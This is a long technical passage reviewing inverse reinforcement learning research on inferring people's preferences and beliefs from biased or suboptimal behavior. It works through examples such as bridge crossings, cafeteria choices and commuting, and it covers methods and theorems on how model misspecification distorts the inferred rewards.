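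The researchers concluded that the servers chose nearly optimally given what they believed, but were wrong about their own and their opponents' strengths and weaknesses. With accurate beliefs and the best serving strategy, Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic would rise from 71% to 91.5%. This estimate assumes the receiver doesn't adapt, though a receiver would eventually notice a fixed pattern. But the researchers also found significant gains from more random strategies that are harder to detect.

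The inferred beliefs depend on how far ahead the servers plan. In most cases, the best-fitting model was one in which they tried to win the current point. A model in which they planned for the whole service game could explain their serves only if their beliefs were much too pessimistic, and the researchers nearly always rejected it. Rawat and Rust add that the method needed restrictions on the form the beliefs could take, even when the goal was known.

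False beliefs can also account for a large share of movement errors. *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* (Golub, Yu and Chase, 2015) studied monkeys using a brain-machine interface, which turns brain activity into movement. About 65% of the monkeys' movement errors came from a mismatch between how they expected the interface to respond and how it actually responded.

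Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent reveal how its environment works. Their algorithm gives the agent a choice between two goals and uses its choice to judge which one is easier to achieve. If the agent can handle goals with up to n steps in sequence, and its success rate is at most a fraction δ below the best possible, the error in estimating a transition probability P is at most

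√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an even chance, this is 0.1 with n = 51 and δ = 0. We can't infer anything about the probabilities from goals that the agent must reach in a single step.

The theorem is less useful for finding false beliefs, because it assumes the agent is good at all of these goals. Someone who is badly wrong about one part of the world will fail at the goals that depend on it. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) recognizes that no agent is equally good at everything, and studies one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on that transition. This seems closer to how people are, since someone can know the roads well and still be wrong about a bridge.

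### When goals and beliefs are both unknown

Suppose someone can cross a bridge or take a longer road, and takes the road 88% of the time. Crossing saves time worth 3, and an accident would mean a loss of 1,000. With β = 1, the observer can infer that crossing seems worse than the road to this person by 2. The person's dislike of crossing and the expected loss from an accident must therefore add up to 5, but the observer can't tell from the behavior how much comes from each.

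| Account | Dislike of crossing | Believed chance of an accident | How often they would cross if convinced it was safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes the bridge | 5 | 0 | 12% |
| Thinks it unsafe | 0 | 1 in 200 | 95% |
| Some of both | 2.5 | 1 in 400 | 62% |

If the bridge is safe, an observer who assumes that the person knows this will choose the first account. An assistant that relied on that account would plan routes around the bridge for years, when the person may only have needed to see an inspection report. The observer may also not know how bad an accident would be for the person. A 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident with a disutility of 5,000 has the same effect on behavior as a 1 in 200 chance of one with a disutility of 1,000.

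Even when a person's beliefs are known, their policy contains too few numbers to determine their rewards. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns to show that this gap is much wider when the beliefs are also unknown. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 20 unknown rewards, and a full description of the person's beliefs about transitions adds 180 more unknowns. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also treats an agent's beliefs about the world as only partly identifiable from its behavior, which limits predictions of how the agent will act when conditions change.

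Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a person's rewards and beliefs together. They point out that without further restrictions, an observer can't tell whether an action has a high reward or the person is too optimistic about what it will do. They therefore use a prior that favors accurate beliefs. It weights each candidate P̂, a model of what the person believes actions will do, by the probability P̂ gives to the transitions that occurred, raised to the power λ. A higher λ means the observer assumes the person's beliefs are more accurate.

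Suppose the observer has seen this person cross the bridge 100 times without an accident. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 200 per crossing would give such a run a probability of about 61%. The prior favors dislike over fear by about 1.7 to 1 with λ = 1, and by about 150 to 1 with λ = 10. The behavior is the same in both cases, so an observer who uses λ = 10 is more confident only because they assume the person is better informed. Wei and colleagues' method outperformed other IRL methods on simulated robot tasks, but that doesn't show which λ is right for people.

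### What breaks the tie

Another task can help if it involves the same belief but not the same preference. The person who avoids the bridge might also send a valuable parcel by courier. If they pay extra to keep the parcel off the bridge, they probably think the bridge is unsafe, since a dislike of heights would give them no reason to reroute a parcel.

An observer can also use occasions when the person's belief is known. Suppose the person crosses 95% of the time just after an inspection has convinced them that there is no risk. Their dislike of crossing must then be 0. On days when they trust an official notice that puts the risk at 1 in 500, they cross 73% of the time, so they must value an accident at −1,000. The observer can then infer from their ordinary behavior that they normally put the risk at 1 in 200.

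The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a related result that economists have proved for competing firms. An observer can recover a firm's payoffs and its beliefs about its rivals if some variable affects the rivals' behavior but not the firm's own payoff, and the observer knows the firm's beliefs at two values of that variable. A study using this approach found that Burger King had biased beliefs, and that assuming they were accurate made competition seem to matter much less than it did. The survey also describes work by An, Hu and Xiao on decisions with a fixed end date, where choices can reveal beliefs if payoffs and transition probabilities stay constant.

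*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that when people choose between two options on incomplete evidence, less decisive evidence can make their preferences easier to identify. For example, a doctor with a conclusive scan doesn't have to weigh missing a disease against treating a healthy patient, so the decision doesn't show which error the doctor considers worse. An unclear scan forces the doctor to weigh the two errors, but to infer the preference, an observer has to know how likely the doctor thought the disease was.

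The simplest way to learn what someone believes is often to ask. The person avoiding the bridge can probably say whether they think it is safe. Questions work less well for beliefs people use without putting into words. The lunar lander players, when they played without help, gave an average rating of 1.17 out of 7 to the statement that they didn't crash, but 4.58 to the statement that they intuitively understood the game's physics. For such beliefs, watching people attempt known goals is likely to be more reliable than asking.

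A helper can also correct the belief and see whether the behavior changes. In *Getting to Know One Another* (2020), Lee, Fong and colleagues had people work with a robot to collect the items on a shopping list that only the person knew. Neither partner could pick up every item, and neither knew at first what the other could do. Someone who leaves a jar on the shelf may not want it, may be unable to lift it, or may expect the robot to fetch it. The robot kept track of what its partner seemed to want and be able to do, and could deliberately show that it could not pick up an item. In simulations and a study with 28 people, this led to more accurate beliefs and better results on the task. In the bridge example, the helper could show the person the inspection report. If they believe it and still take the long road, they probably just dislike the bridge.

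## Estimating a bias that is not known in advance

An observer who suspects temptation, loss aversion or a false belief can build it into the demonstrator model. Often, though, the bias is unknown, and a person may have several at once. An alternative is to learn the bias from data, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behavior alone can't identify it, so every such method needs another assumption.

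The cafeteria customer takes the cake at the front of the counter over the fruit 90% of the time, a log-odds of 2.2, and the observer doesn't know how much of that comes from the cake's position. Suppose the customer also chooses between two identical yogurts and takes the one in front 96% of the time. Nobody prefers one of two identical yogurts, so the whole log-odds of 3.2 must come from position. Since 2.2 − 3.2 = −1, the customer prefers fruit to cake by a log-odds of 1.

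The observer needs to know only that position matters as much for cake as for yogurt, not why it matters. This assumption could easily be false. If people rely less on position when they care about the choice, and the lean toward the cake is really 1, the customer prefers cake by 1.2.

### A learned model of how people plan

Shah and colleagues tried this on a larger scale, with a neural network in place of the single number for position. The network takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Its layers imitate the repeated Bellman updates of an exact planner, but training can change what each update does. The network is differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a small change to any part of it, or to the reward, would change the policy. Training can therefore hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network until it reproduces the demonstrator's behavior, or hold the network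 fixed and adjust the rewards.

The researchers tested two methods that both assume the demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments. They call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. One method also assumes that the observer knows the demonstrator's rewards in some tasks. It trains the planner on those tasks, then uses it to infer the rewards in the rest. The other method assumes instead that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the inferred rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behavior.

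The demonstrators were simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids, with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Agents sometimes slipped sideways when they moved. One agent was optimal and five were biased: a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic agent, an overconfident agent that overestimated the probability of each move's most likely result, and an underconfident agent that underestimated it. Six more agents were noisy versions of these. Each method used 8,000 policies. The method with known rewards was given the rewards for 7,000 of them and tested on the other 1,000.

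The score is the reward a perfect planner would earn using the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum reward. The columns for biased agents show averages over the five biases.

| Method | Optimal | Biased | Noisy | Biased and noisy | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 86.9 | 86.5 | 91.4 | 92.7 | 89.5 |
| Learned planner, near-optimal start | 88.5 | 86.6 | 91.3 | 84.7 | 86.4 |
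| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 73.9 | 74.8 | 90.7 | 83.6 | 79.7 |
| Network that assumes optimality | 87.3 | 86.4 | 8.5 | 55.1 | 67.0 |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimality | 98.1 | 95.3 | 8.7 | 56.0 | 71.9 |

Overall, learning the planner did better than either fixed assumption. The largest gains came with noisy hyperbolic discounters, for which the method with known rewards scored over 98% and assuming noisy rationality scored about 76%. But for agents that were biased and not noisy, learning the planner did no better than assuming optimality. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because these agents usually reached the best square in the end. An observer who knows which square is best can go there and stay, so most other errors have little effect on the score.

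The last row shows how much is lost by using a network instead of an exact planner. The exact planner scored about 10 points more than the learned ones on the optimal agent and about 9 points more on the biased agents, even though it made the wrong assumption about all the biased agents. The researchers therefore concluded that the loss from a learned planner outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. This conclusion doesn't extend to the noisy agents, where the exact planner did very badly. The researchers didn't test an exact planner with a suitable noise level.

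Without its near-optimal start, the second method's score fell to 2.6%. Yet this version was the best at predicting what the optimal agent would do on grids with new walls. It was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the version with the near-optimal start, so an observer who checked only the predictions would have chosen it. It had learned the wrong planner and the wrong rewards, which together produced the right behavior, as the impossibility theorem shows can happen.

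### Going straight from behavior to rewards

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) drop the learned planner and instead train a network on examples of behavior with known rewards to predict rewards directly from behavior. For all twelve agents on the 2019 grids, this scored close to 100% and matched or beat the earlier method with known rewards. So the learned planner was the weak point in 2019, at least on this test. The new method still assumes that the observer knows some of the rewards.

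Known rewards can correct even behavior that looks perverse. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to reach a point, but the demonstrations showed it circling the point's mirror image on the other side of the table. After training on 1,280 tasks, Schwarzer and colleagues' method scored 0.93, where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means ending as far from it as the arm started. An arm trained on the true rewards scored 0.96. Three standard imitation methods had negative scores, meaning that the arm ended up farther from the goal, on average, than it started. In a harder task, the demonstrations showed the arm only pointing to where an object should go, never picking it up. The method scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for training on the true rewards.

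Schwarzer and colleagues also prove that with enough data and a suitable network, the inferred reward approaches the average of the rewards that could have produced the behavior, weighted by their probability. No method can do better on average, but this one still can't distinguish between rewards that produce the same behavior. The student who thinks a week off is harmless waits 73% of the time whether the paper is worth 10 or 1,000, so the method would return roughly the average worth of a paper in its training examples.

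Those examples have to come from the same distribution as the cases of interest, with the same mix of biases and preferences. The method also needs many of them. With 80 tasks and 100 labeled situations in each, the score for reaching fell to 0.50 and the score for moving objects fell to 0.02. When the labels did not cover places the arm could reach, the inferred reward was sometimes mistakenly high there, and the arm moved toward those places. A laboratory could collect such examples by assigning goals to volunteers, but people may not pursue an assigned goal the way they pursue their own.

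Shah and colleagues recommended a middle ground between learning everything and assuming a particular bias. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* is an example. Its method assumes that everyone runs the same planning procedure but stops after a different amount of computation, and it estimates each person's stopping point along with their goal. It therefore assumes the kind of bias and learns only its strength. The method matched or beat noisily rational models on navigation routes, human utterances and human chess games, and the estimated stopping points correlated with the chess players' skill.

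### Pooling people who want the same thing

An observer who doesn't know anyone's rewards may still be able to watch several people who want the same thing but make different mistakes. Beliaev and Pedarsani's method relies on having such a group, and estimates a shared reward along with a distortion and noise level for each demonstrator. The fit alone could set the shared reward to zero and explain everyone's behavior by their distortions, so Beliaev and Pedarsani penalize large distortions. This keeps the estimated shared reward near the average of what the demonstrators seem to want.

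Averaging across customers doesn't require a known bias, but it assumes that biases average out to zero. Suppose four customers all prefer fruit to cake by 1, and their biases toward cake are 3, 1, −1 and −3. They then appear to prefer cake by 2, 0, −2 and −4, which averages to the correct −1. But if the cake is at the front and the biases are 2.2, 3.2, 3.2 and 4.2, the apparent preference for cake averages 2.2, which leads to the wrong conclusion that everyone prefers cake.

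Beliaev and Pedarsani met this condition in their grid-world simulations by drawing the distortions at random around zero. The resulting policies did 30.3% better on average than those from ordinary IRL, which can do no better than the average demonstrator. In two Atari games, they combined recordings of a trained program with recordings of human players. Their method scored 17% higher than a similar one that treated all the recordings as coming from a single source. They do not guarantee that the method recovers the true reward.

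Pooling also adds unknowns. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study experts who share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. Not knowing the discount factors enlarges the set of feasible rewards, so the reward is harder to identify.

### Limiting how much each person loses

An observer who can't describe someone's mistakes may still know roughly how bad they are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti et al., 2024) combines one optimal expert with others whose maximum regret the observer knows. In the student example, the optimal student who starts on time shows only that the paper is worth at least 1.85. Suppose a second student wants the same things but waits, and the observer knows that waiting leaves this student at most 5 worse off. Then 0.54r − 1 ≤ 5, so the paper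 is worth at most about 11.1, an upper limit that optimal behavior alone could not provide.

The second student adds no information if they behave exactly like the first, or if the limit is so loose that no plausible reward would violate it. Poiani and colleagues also prove that getting this extra information takes more observations when people are less predictable.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do not assume an optimal expert. The observer instead sets a maximum regret ε for each demonstrator and keeps every reward function under which all demonstrators stay within their limits. These limits take the place of a known bias. The method assumes nothing about how people choose, but it does assume that the limits don't exclude the true reward.

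Regret depends on the best possible value, which is awkward to compute for every candidate reward. Kim and colleagues avoid this with an extra unknown v(s) for each state:

(1 − γ) E[v(s₀)] − Σ R(s,a) d(s,a) ≤ ε for each demonstrator

v(s) ≥ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) for each state and action

d(s,a) is the discounted share of time the demonstrator spends taking action a in state s, so the sum in the first line is the demonstrator's average reward. The second line keeps v at least as high as the best achievable value, so the first line can hold only if the demonstrator's regret is at most ε. Every condition is linear in R and v, so standard linear programming software can search the whole set. Kim and colleagues also fix the scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1.

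### Two drivers who each know half the way

Ana and Ben drive across town every day and want the same things. They can take a bridge or a ferry, and after that a tunnel or a hill road. The bridge is really better than the ferry by 4 and the tunnel better than the hill road by 4, but the observer knows neither number and calls them x and y. Ana always takes the bridge and then tosses a coin between the tunnel and the hill road. Ben tosses a coin between the bridge and the ferry and then always takes the tunnel. Each of them loses 2 per trip on average, and the observer correctly declares a limit of 2 for both:

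max(0, −x) + |y|/2 ≤ 2 (Ana)

max(0, −y) + |x|/2 ≤ 2 (Ben)

Ana's behavior alone shows that y is between −4 and 4 and that x is above −2. Ben's behavior alone shows that x is between −4 and 4 and that y is above −2. Together they show that both numbers are between −2 and 4. Someone who took the bridge and the tunnel based on both drivers' behavior would lose at most 2.7 per trip if that evidence was misleading, compared with 4 if they relied on either driver alone.

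The constraints still allow the ferry to be better, so the observer needs a rule for choosing one reward function. Kim and colleagues choose the one that gives the demonstrators, on average, the largest advantage over a baseline policy that the observer expects to be much worse. If the baseline tosses a coin at both points, Ana and Ben's average advantage is (x + y)/4. This is largest at x = 4 and y = 4, which are the true values. The observer can therefore learn the best route and how much it matters from two drivers, neither of whom is close to optimal.

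That success depends on the limits the observer declares. If the observer declares 1 instead of 2, the same rule gives x = 2 and y = 2, and the true values are no longer in the feasible set. If the city then adds a toll of 3 on the bridge, the bridge is still better by 1, but the observer thinks it is worse by 1 and sends both drivers to the ferry. If the observer declares 0, the only values left are x = 0 and y = 0, which would mean that neither driver cares which way they go.

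If the limits on regret are too tight, the observer will not run into a contradiction that reveals the mistake. A reward function that values everything equally gives everyone zero regret, so it satisfies any set of limits, both here and in Kim and colleagues' general method.

A shared bias causes a different failure. Suppose both drivers always take the ferry because an old sign says that the bridge is closed. They lose 4 each, and the observer correctly declares a limit of 4, which rules out only values of x above 4. The rule for choosing a reward then selects the one that most strongly favors the ferry, since that gives the drivers the largest advantage over tossing a coin. Adding a hundred more drivers who had read the same sign would change nothing. Adding one driver who always took the bridge would help a great deal if the observer knew that this driver was losing at most 0.5, because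 the ferry could then be better by at most 0.5.

### What the theorems guarantee

Adding a demonstrator can shrink the feasible set of rewards but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks exactly when, under some reward still in it, the new demonstrator's regret would exceed their declared limit. No remaining reward puts the extra ferry drivers above their limits, so adding them does not shrink the set.

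People who do something new are more informative. If earlier demonstrators covered n combinations of state and action, and a newcomer spends a share α of their time outside these, a declared limit below α/n is enough to shrink the set. With n = 50 and α = 0.2, that means a limit below 0.004. This is less strict than it looks, because when rewards add up to 1, the average reward per combination is also tiny.

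Shrinking is not the same as finding the right answer. To measure the remaining error, Kim and colleagues take the truly optimal behavior d* and ask how large its regret could be under any reward still in the set. If the answer is zero, every remaining reward agrees that d* is optimal. They prove that the error is at most

‖d − d*‖₁ + ε

where d can be any one demonstrator's behavior or any weighted average of several, ε is the matching average of their limits, and ‖d − d*‖₁ adds up the differences in time spent on each action. In a single repeated choice, someone who picks the wrong option 5% of the time is 0.1 away from optimal. With a limit of 0.02, the error is at most 0.12.

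A second theorem does not require any demonstrator to be near-optimal. It applies when the demonstrators' different errors let the observer rule out every seriously wrong reward, meaning one under which d* has regret above δ. For each such reward, there must be a demonstrator and a reference reward under which d* is optimal and the demonstrator's regret is within δ of their limit. Switching from the reference reward to the wrong one must also raise the value of d* by more than it raises the demonstrator's. The demonstrator's regret under the wrong reward then exceeds their limit, so the observer can discard that reward.

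Kim and colleagues call this condition sufficient coverage, but it also requires precise limits. A limit that is too low excludes the right reward, so an observer who knows only that someone loses between 2 and 10 would have to set the limit at 10. The slack in that limit leaves room for wrong rewards, and the observer might learn very little.

### Why likelihoods and rankings can stay wrong

Methods that maximize likelihood assign high rewards to whatever people do often. Suppose fruit is better than cake, but one careful customer takes fruit 90% of the time while nine others always take cake. The observer trusts the careful customer more, setting β = 5 for them and β = 0.5 for each of the others. The best fit still ranks cake above fruit, because the nine customers' choices together outweigh the careful customer's.

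Now suppose the two rewards add up to 1, and the observer declares a loss limit of 0.1 for the careful customer and 1 for the others. If cake were better by D, the careful customer would lose 0.9D, so D can be at most 0.11, however many cake eaters there are. Kim and colleagues use a similar case to prove that, under any fixed rule for turning limits into values of β, enough poor demonstrators can overturn the evidence from a good one. The proof doesn't cover Beliaev and Pedarsani's full method, which estimates the noise and the distortions from the data.

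Methods that learn from rankings can fail in a similar way. Suppose one customer always takes fruit, two take cake 95% of the time and fruit otherwise, and a fourth always takes potato chips. The observer knows only that the first three each choose better than the fourth. The reward function that best fits these comparisons assigns all the reward to cake, since that explains two of the three especially well. Kim and colleagues' method gets this case right because the observer has also declared a limit of zero for the fruit eater. The test is somewhat unfair, since ranking the fruit eater above the two cake eaters would have corrected the other method too.

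### Portals and arithmetic

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that offered detours. The simulated demonstrators knew how to use some portals and ignored the rest. The table shows the regret of the truly best policy under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps. Lower regret is better.

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
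|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Declared limits | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum likelihood | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Declared limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Maximum likelihood | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When each demonstrator knows one more portal than the last, the twentieth is optimal, so some improvement is expected. The other case is more impressive. There, 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignore any given portal, but the method still learns nearly the right reward because every portal has someone who uses it correctly. Kim and colleagues declared a limit of 0.1 for everyone, so the method can work without a separate estimate for each person. They also set β = 1 for everyone in the likelihood method, and a better choice might have narrowed the gap.

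Kim and colleagues then trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to score solutions to arithmetic problems. Each solution was a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Five simulated demonstrators each knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. They measured how often the model scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool. With declared limits, this rate rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five. The likelihood method averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing. Kim and colleagues attribute this to fitting the reward to pooled data from demonstrators who were all suboptimal.

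This experiment makes the problem easier than it would be with people. The baseline policy for the declared-limits method wrote "unknown" for every tool. Since the method searches for rewards that favor the demonstrators over the baseline, the choice of baseline already identified which outputs were mistakes. The likelihood method was not given this information. Human raters don't label their errors, and several of them may make the same one.

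### Where a limit could come from

A limit on regret is a claim about the reward function the observer is trying to learn. To say that Ana loses at most 2 per trip by her own standards, the observer must already know something about those standards. Poiani and colleagues give the example of racing drivers with different levels of skill. Lap times can show how far an amateur is behind a professional only because everyone agrees that the aim is to drive fast.

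When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and gradually tightening them while checking performance on validation data. That check requires tasks where the observer can already tell good results from bad, so it again depends on known rewards, as in the yogurt example.

The observer could also ask people how much worse off they think their mistakes make them. Someone who doesn't notice a bias will give too low a figure, and using that figure as a limit on regret can exclude the truth without any warning. The naive gym-goer, for instance, expects to use the membership and would report a regret of zero.

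## Checking how far a wrong model distorts the result

No demonstrator model will describe a real person exactly, so an observer needs to know whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward function. Two results on this question seem to conflict but are compatible, because they concern different situations. Skalse and Abate proved that an arbitrarily small modeling error can badly distort the inferred reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan found in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) that the error in the reward usually shrinks along with the error in the model.

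### What the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023) used two standards to judge a reward function inferred with the wrong demonstrator model. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward function to have the same optimal policies as the true one. The stricter standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

Skalse and Abate proved that an observer who assumes noisy rationality meets the weaker standard exactly when the person's most frequent action in every state is the best one. If several actions tie for best, the person must take them equally often. The errors can otherwise follow any pattern. The proof assumes that the person takes every action at least occasionally, but they expect most algorithms to treat an action that never occurs as merely rare.

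Several people in the earlier examples fail this test. The cafeteria customer usually takes cake, the student who thinks a week off is harmless usually waits, the loss-averse person usually turns down the bet on a concert ticket, and the naive gym-goer usually skips the workout.

If the same bias is weaker, an observer who ignores it can still rank the options correctly. The customer would still take fruit more often than cake if the cake's position added less than 1 to its appeal. The student would usually start on time if they thought a week off left less than a 79% chance of making the deadline. If they put the chance at 75%, they would wait about 41% of the time. An observer who assumes the student knows the true odds would then correctly infer that starting on time is better, but would estimate the paper's worth at 2.5 instead of 10. Accepting the colleague's offer of help makes sense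 only if the paper is worth at least 2.86, so the observer would wrongly advise the student to decline. An observer who ranks the original options correctly can therefore still give bad advice about a new choice.

Confusing the two standard kinds of noise can also violate the condition. At the taxi driver's fork, all three routes are equally good, so a driver who follows the entropy-bonus model takes the road with two routes two-thirds of the time. An observer who assumes action-by-action noise infers that this road is better by about 0.7. The observer would still favor the two-route road if the other road were better by 0.3.

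The stricter standard requires recovering the full ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate proved that the noisy model meets it only if the observer is wrong about nothing except the value of β. Suppose the cafeteria also sells yogurt, and the customer values fruit at 1, yogurt at 0.5 and cake at 0. Always taking yogurt is then as good as tossing a coin between fruit and cake. A wrong β multiplies all three values by the same number, which preserves this tie, but almost any other distortion breaks it.

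The person's β must also be the same in every situation. Suppose someone chooses carefully at work (β = 2) and carelessly at lunch (β = 0.5). If the stakes are the same in both, an observer who assumes a single β will infer that the choices at work matter four times as much.

If the full ranking has to be right, the entropy-bonus model likewise tolerates only a wrong weight on the bonus. The optimality model tolerates no error under either standard. If the student starts on time in 99 terms and late in one, an observer who takes optimality literally must conclude that both choices are equally good, which would make the paper worth exactly 1.85. This is a harsh test of the optimality model, since the model uses only which actions the person ever takes as evidence.

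Skalse and Abate also point out that any behavior in which every action sometimes occurs fits the noisy model perfectly under some reward function. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the person is noisily rational, unless the observer has restricted the possible rewards.

### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

Under both of these standards, a near miss is a complete failure. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, by the same researchers, uses a finer measure called the STARC (standardized reward comparison) distance. It first removes differences between two reward functions that don't affect how policies rank, namely those that come from potential shaping or from moving reward between the possible results of an action. It then scales both reward functions to length 1 and takes half the straight-line distance between them.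 The distance is 0 if the two functions rank all policies the same way, and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

An ordinary distance between reward functions would be misleading here. Multiplying every reward by 100 moves the reward function a long way but changes no decision. A reward function with very small values is close to its own negative, although the two rank the options in opposite order.

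The table applies the STARC distance to the example of the customer choosing among three desserts. The observer mistakes the effect of the cake's position on the customer's choice for part of the cake's value.

| Lean toward cake | Inferred values of fruit, yogurt, cake | Inferred order | STARC distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1, 0.5, 0.2 | Fruit, yogurt, cake | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 1, 0.5, 0.8 | Fruit, cake, yogurt | 0.55 |
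| 3.2 | 1, 0.5, 3.2 | Cake, fruit, yogurt | 0.94 |

With a lean of 0.2, the observer ranks the desserts correctly, but the distance is slightly above 0 because the observer thinks a coin toss between fruit and cake is better than yogurt. With a lean of 0.8, the observer serves the right dessert as long as there is fruit, but the wrong one once the fruit runs out.

The distance is useful because it gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret. Skalse and Abate measure regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. They proved that switching to a policy that scores higher under the wrong reward function causes regret of at most a constant times the distance, and that some such switch causes regret of at least a smaller constant times the distance. Any other measure with both properties differs from this one by at most constant factors.

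They then worked out exactly which errors the noisy model tolerates. The inferred reward stays within a given distance of the truth if the biased person behaves like an unbiased, noisily rational person whose reward function is within that distance of the true one. An observer can therefore judge a bias by translating it into a reward, as in the table, which adds the lean to the value of the cake.

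### Small errors without a safe limit

Two demonstrator models that always predict nearly the same behavior can lead us to infer very different rewards. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* proves that this can happen with any model in which behavior changes smoothly with the reward, including both standard noisy models. However small a difference in behavior we allow, there are two reward functions that are almost as far apart as possible but produce behavior within that difference.

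The problem arises when people are nearly indifferent. With β = 1, someone who prefers fruit to cake by 0.01 takes fruit 50.25% of the time, and someone who prefers cake by 0.01 takes it 49.75% of the time. A bias that shifts behavior by half a percentage point can therefore make one person's choices look like the other's. Random variation can also hide the difference. Even after 40,000 choices, the standard error is a quarter of a percentage point, as large as either person's departure from 50%.

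Skalse and Abate acknowledge in a longer 2024 paper, later published in *Artificial Intelligence*, that their main proof concerns only reward functions very close to zero, which may be unlikely in practice. Setting a minimum size for reward functions doesn't solve the problem, because potential shaping can make a reward function large without affecting behavior. Still, a mistake about someone who barely cares which dessert they get does little harm. The result is more worrying for people who care a lot but choose very erratically, since their behavior also looks close to random.

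A nearly right discount factor does not always give nearly right policies. Skalse and Abate proved this in 2024, having presumed in 2023 that it would and left the question for later work.

Suppose the commuter can either walk to the office, which is worth 2, or take the bus to the café and go on to the office from there. An observer who assumes γ = 0.90 finds that the commuter's choices fit a reward of 0 for the bus ride and 3.3 for leaving the café. But the observer could also add a potential of 1,000 to the café. This adds 0.90 × 1,000 = 900 to the reward for the ride and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for leaving. The effect on the value of taking the bus depends on the discount factor:

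With γ = 0.90: 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0

With γ = 0.99: 900 − 0.99 × 1,000 = −90

With a discount factor of 0.90, the two reward functions fit the commuter's behavior equally well. But if the commuter's true discount factor is 0.99 and an assistant later plans with that value, the bus scores about 1.3 higher than walking under the original reward function, while walking scores about 89 higher under the one with the added potential. The STARC distance between the two reward functions is 0 at 0.90 and 1 at 0.99.

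Bringing the two discount factors closer together doesn't remove the problem. With 0.900 and 0.901, a potential of 1,000 leaves a difference of only 1, but a potential of 90,000 leaves a difference of 90 again. Nothing in the behavior limits the size of the potential, so no error in γ is small enough to be safe. The 2024 theorem shows that if γ is wrong at all, the observer can't guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 for any of the three standard models, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. A distance of 0.5 is a large error. By the paper's formula, it corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between reward functions, while unrelated functions are at right angles and about 0.71 apart, though the paper describes functions 0.5 apart as nearly unrelated.

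The commuter's assistant gives wrong advice because it infers the reward with one discount factor and plans with another. If it used 0.90 for both, it would give the right advice about these mornings, because any reward function that reproduces a noisily rational commuter's choices at 0.90 also makes the commuter's most frequent action the best one at 0.90. So correcting the discount factor without inferring the reward again can make the advice worse.

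Skalse and Abate proved the same result for errors in the transition probabilities. It holds because an observer can't tell which of an action's possible outcomes the person wanted. In one of their examples, an agent walks on a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to go straight right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these outcomes, and another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for either diagonal, with the opposite signs for moves to the left. Both average 1 for a step to the right and −1 for a step to the left, so they produce the same behavior. If the floor isn't slippery, the first function favors going right and the second favors going left.

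Published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, and few observers know the exact odds a person faces. If these theorems described the typical case, inverse reinforcement learning could rarely recover what people want.

### Evidence that errors usually stay in proportion

Hong and colleagues studied a more limited problem, in which the observer knows the form of the reward function and must estimate only a few numbers, θ. The observer chooses the θ that makes the recorded actions most likely under the assumed model. Hong and colleagues measured how wrong the model is with the KL divergence, which is the average, over the person's real choices, of the log of the ratio of the true probability to the assumed one. It is 0 when the model is right.

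Hong and colleagues' first theorem shows that a small error in the model of the demonstrator can cause a large error in the inferred θ. It concerns continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any data set and any assumed model, they construct a demonstrator whose behavior is extremely close to the model in every situation, and who is most likely to take exactly the recorded actions. Yet the squared error in θ is more than half of the largest possible squared error. The constructed demonstrator is strongly drawn to a tiny range around each recorded action, but only if θ has its true value. A real person would have to be strongly drawn to turning the wheel by 21.37 degrees and hardly at all to 21.36, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

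Their positive result requires strong log-concavity. As θ varies, the log of each action's probability must follow a curve that bends downward everywhere, by at least some amount c. The curve then has only one peak, so an action that has started to become less likely as θ rises can't become more likely again. If both the true and the assumed behavior meet this condition, then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

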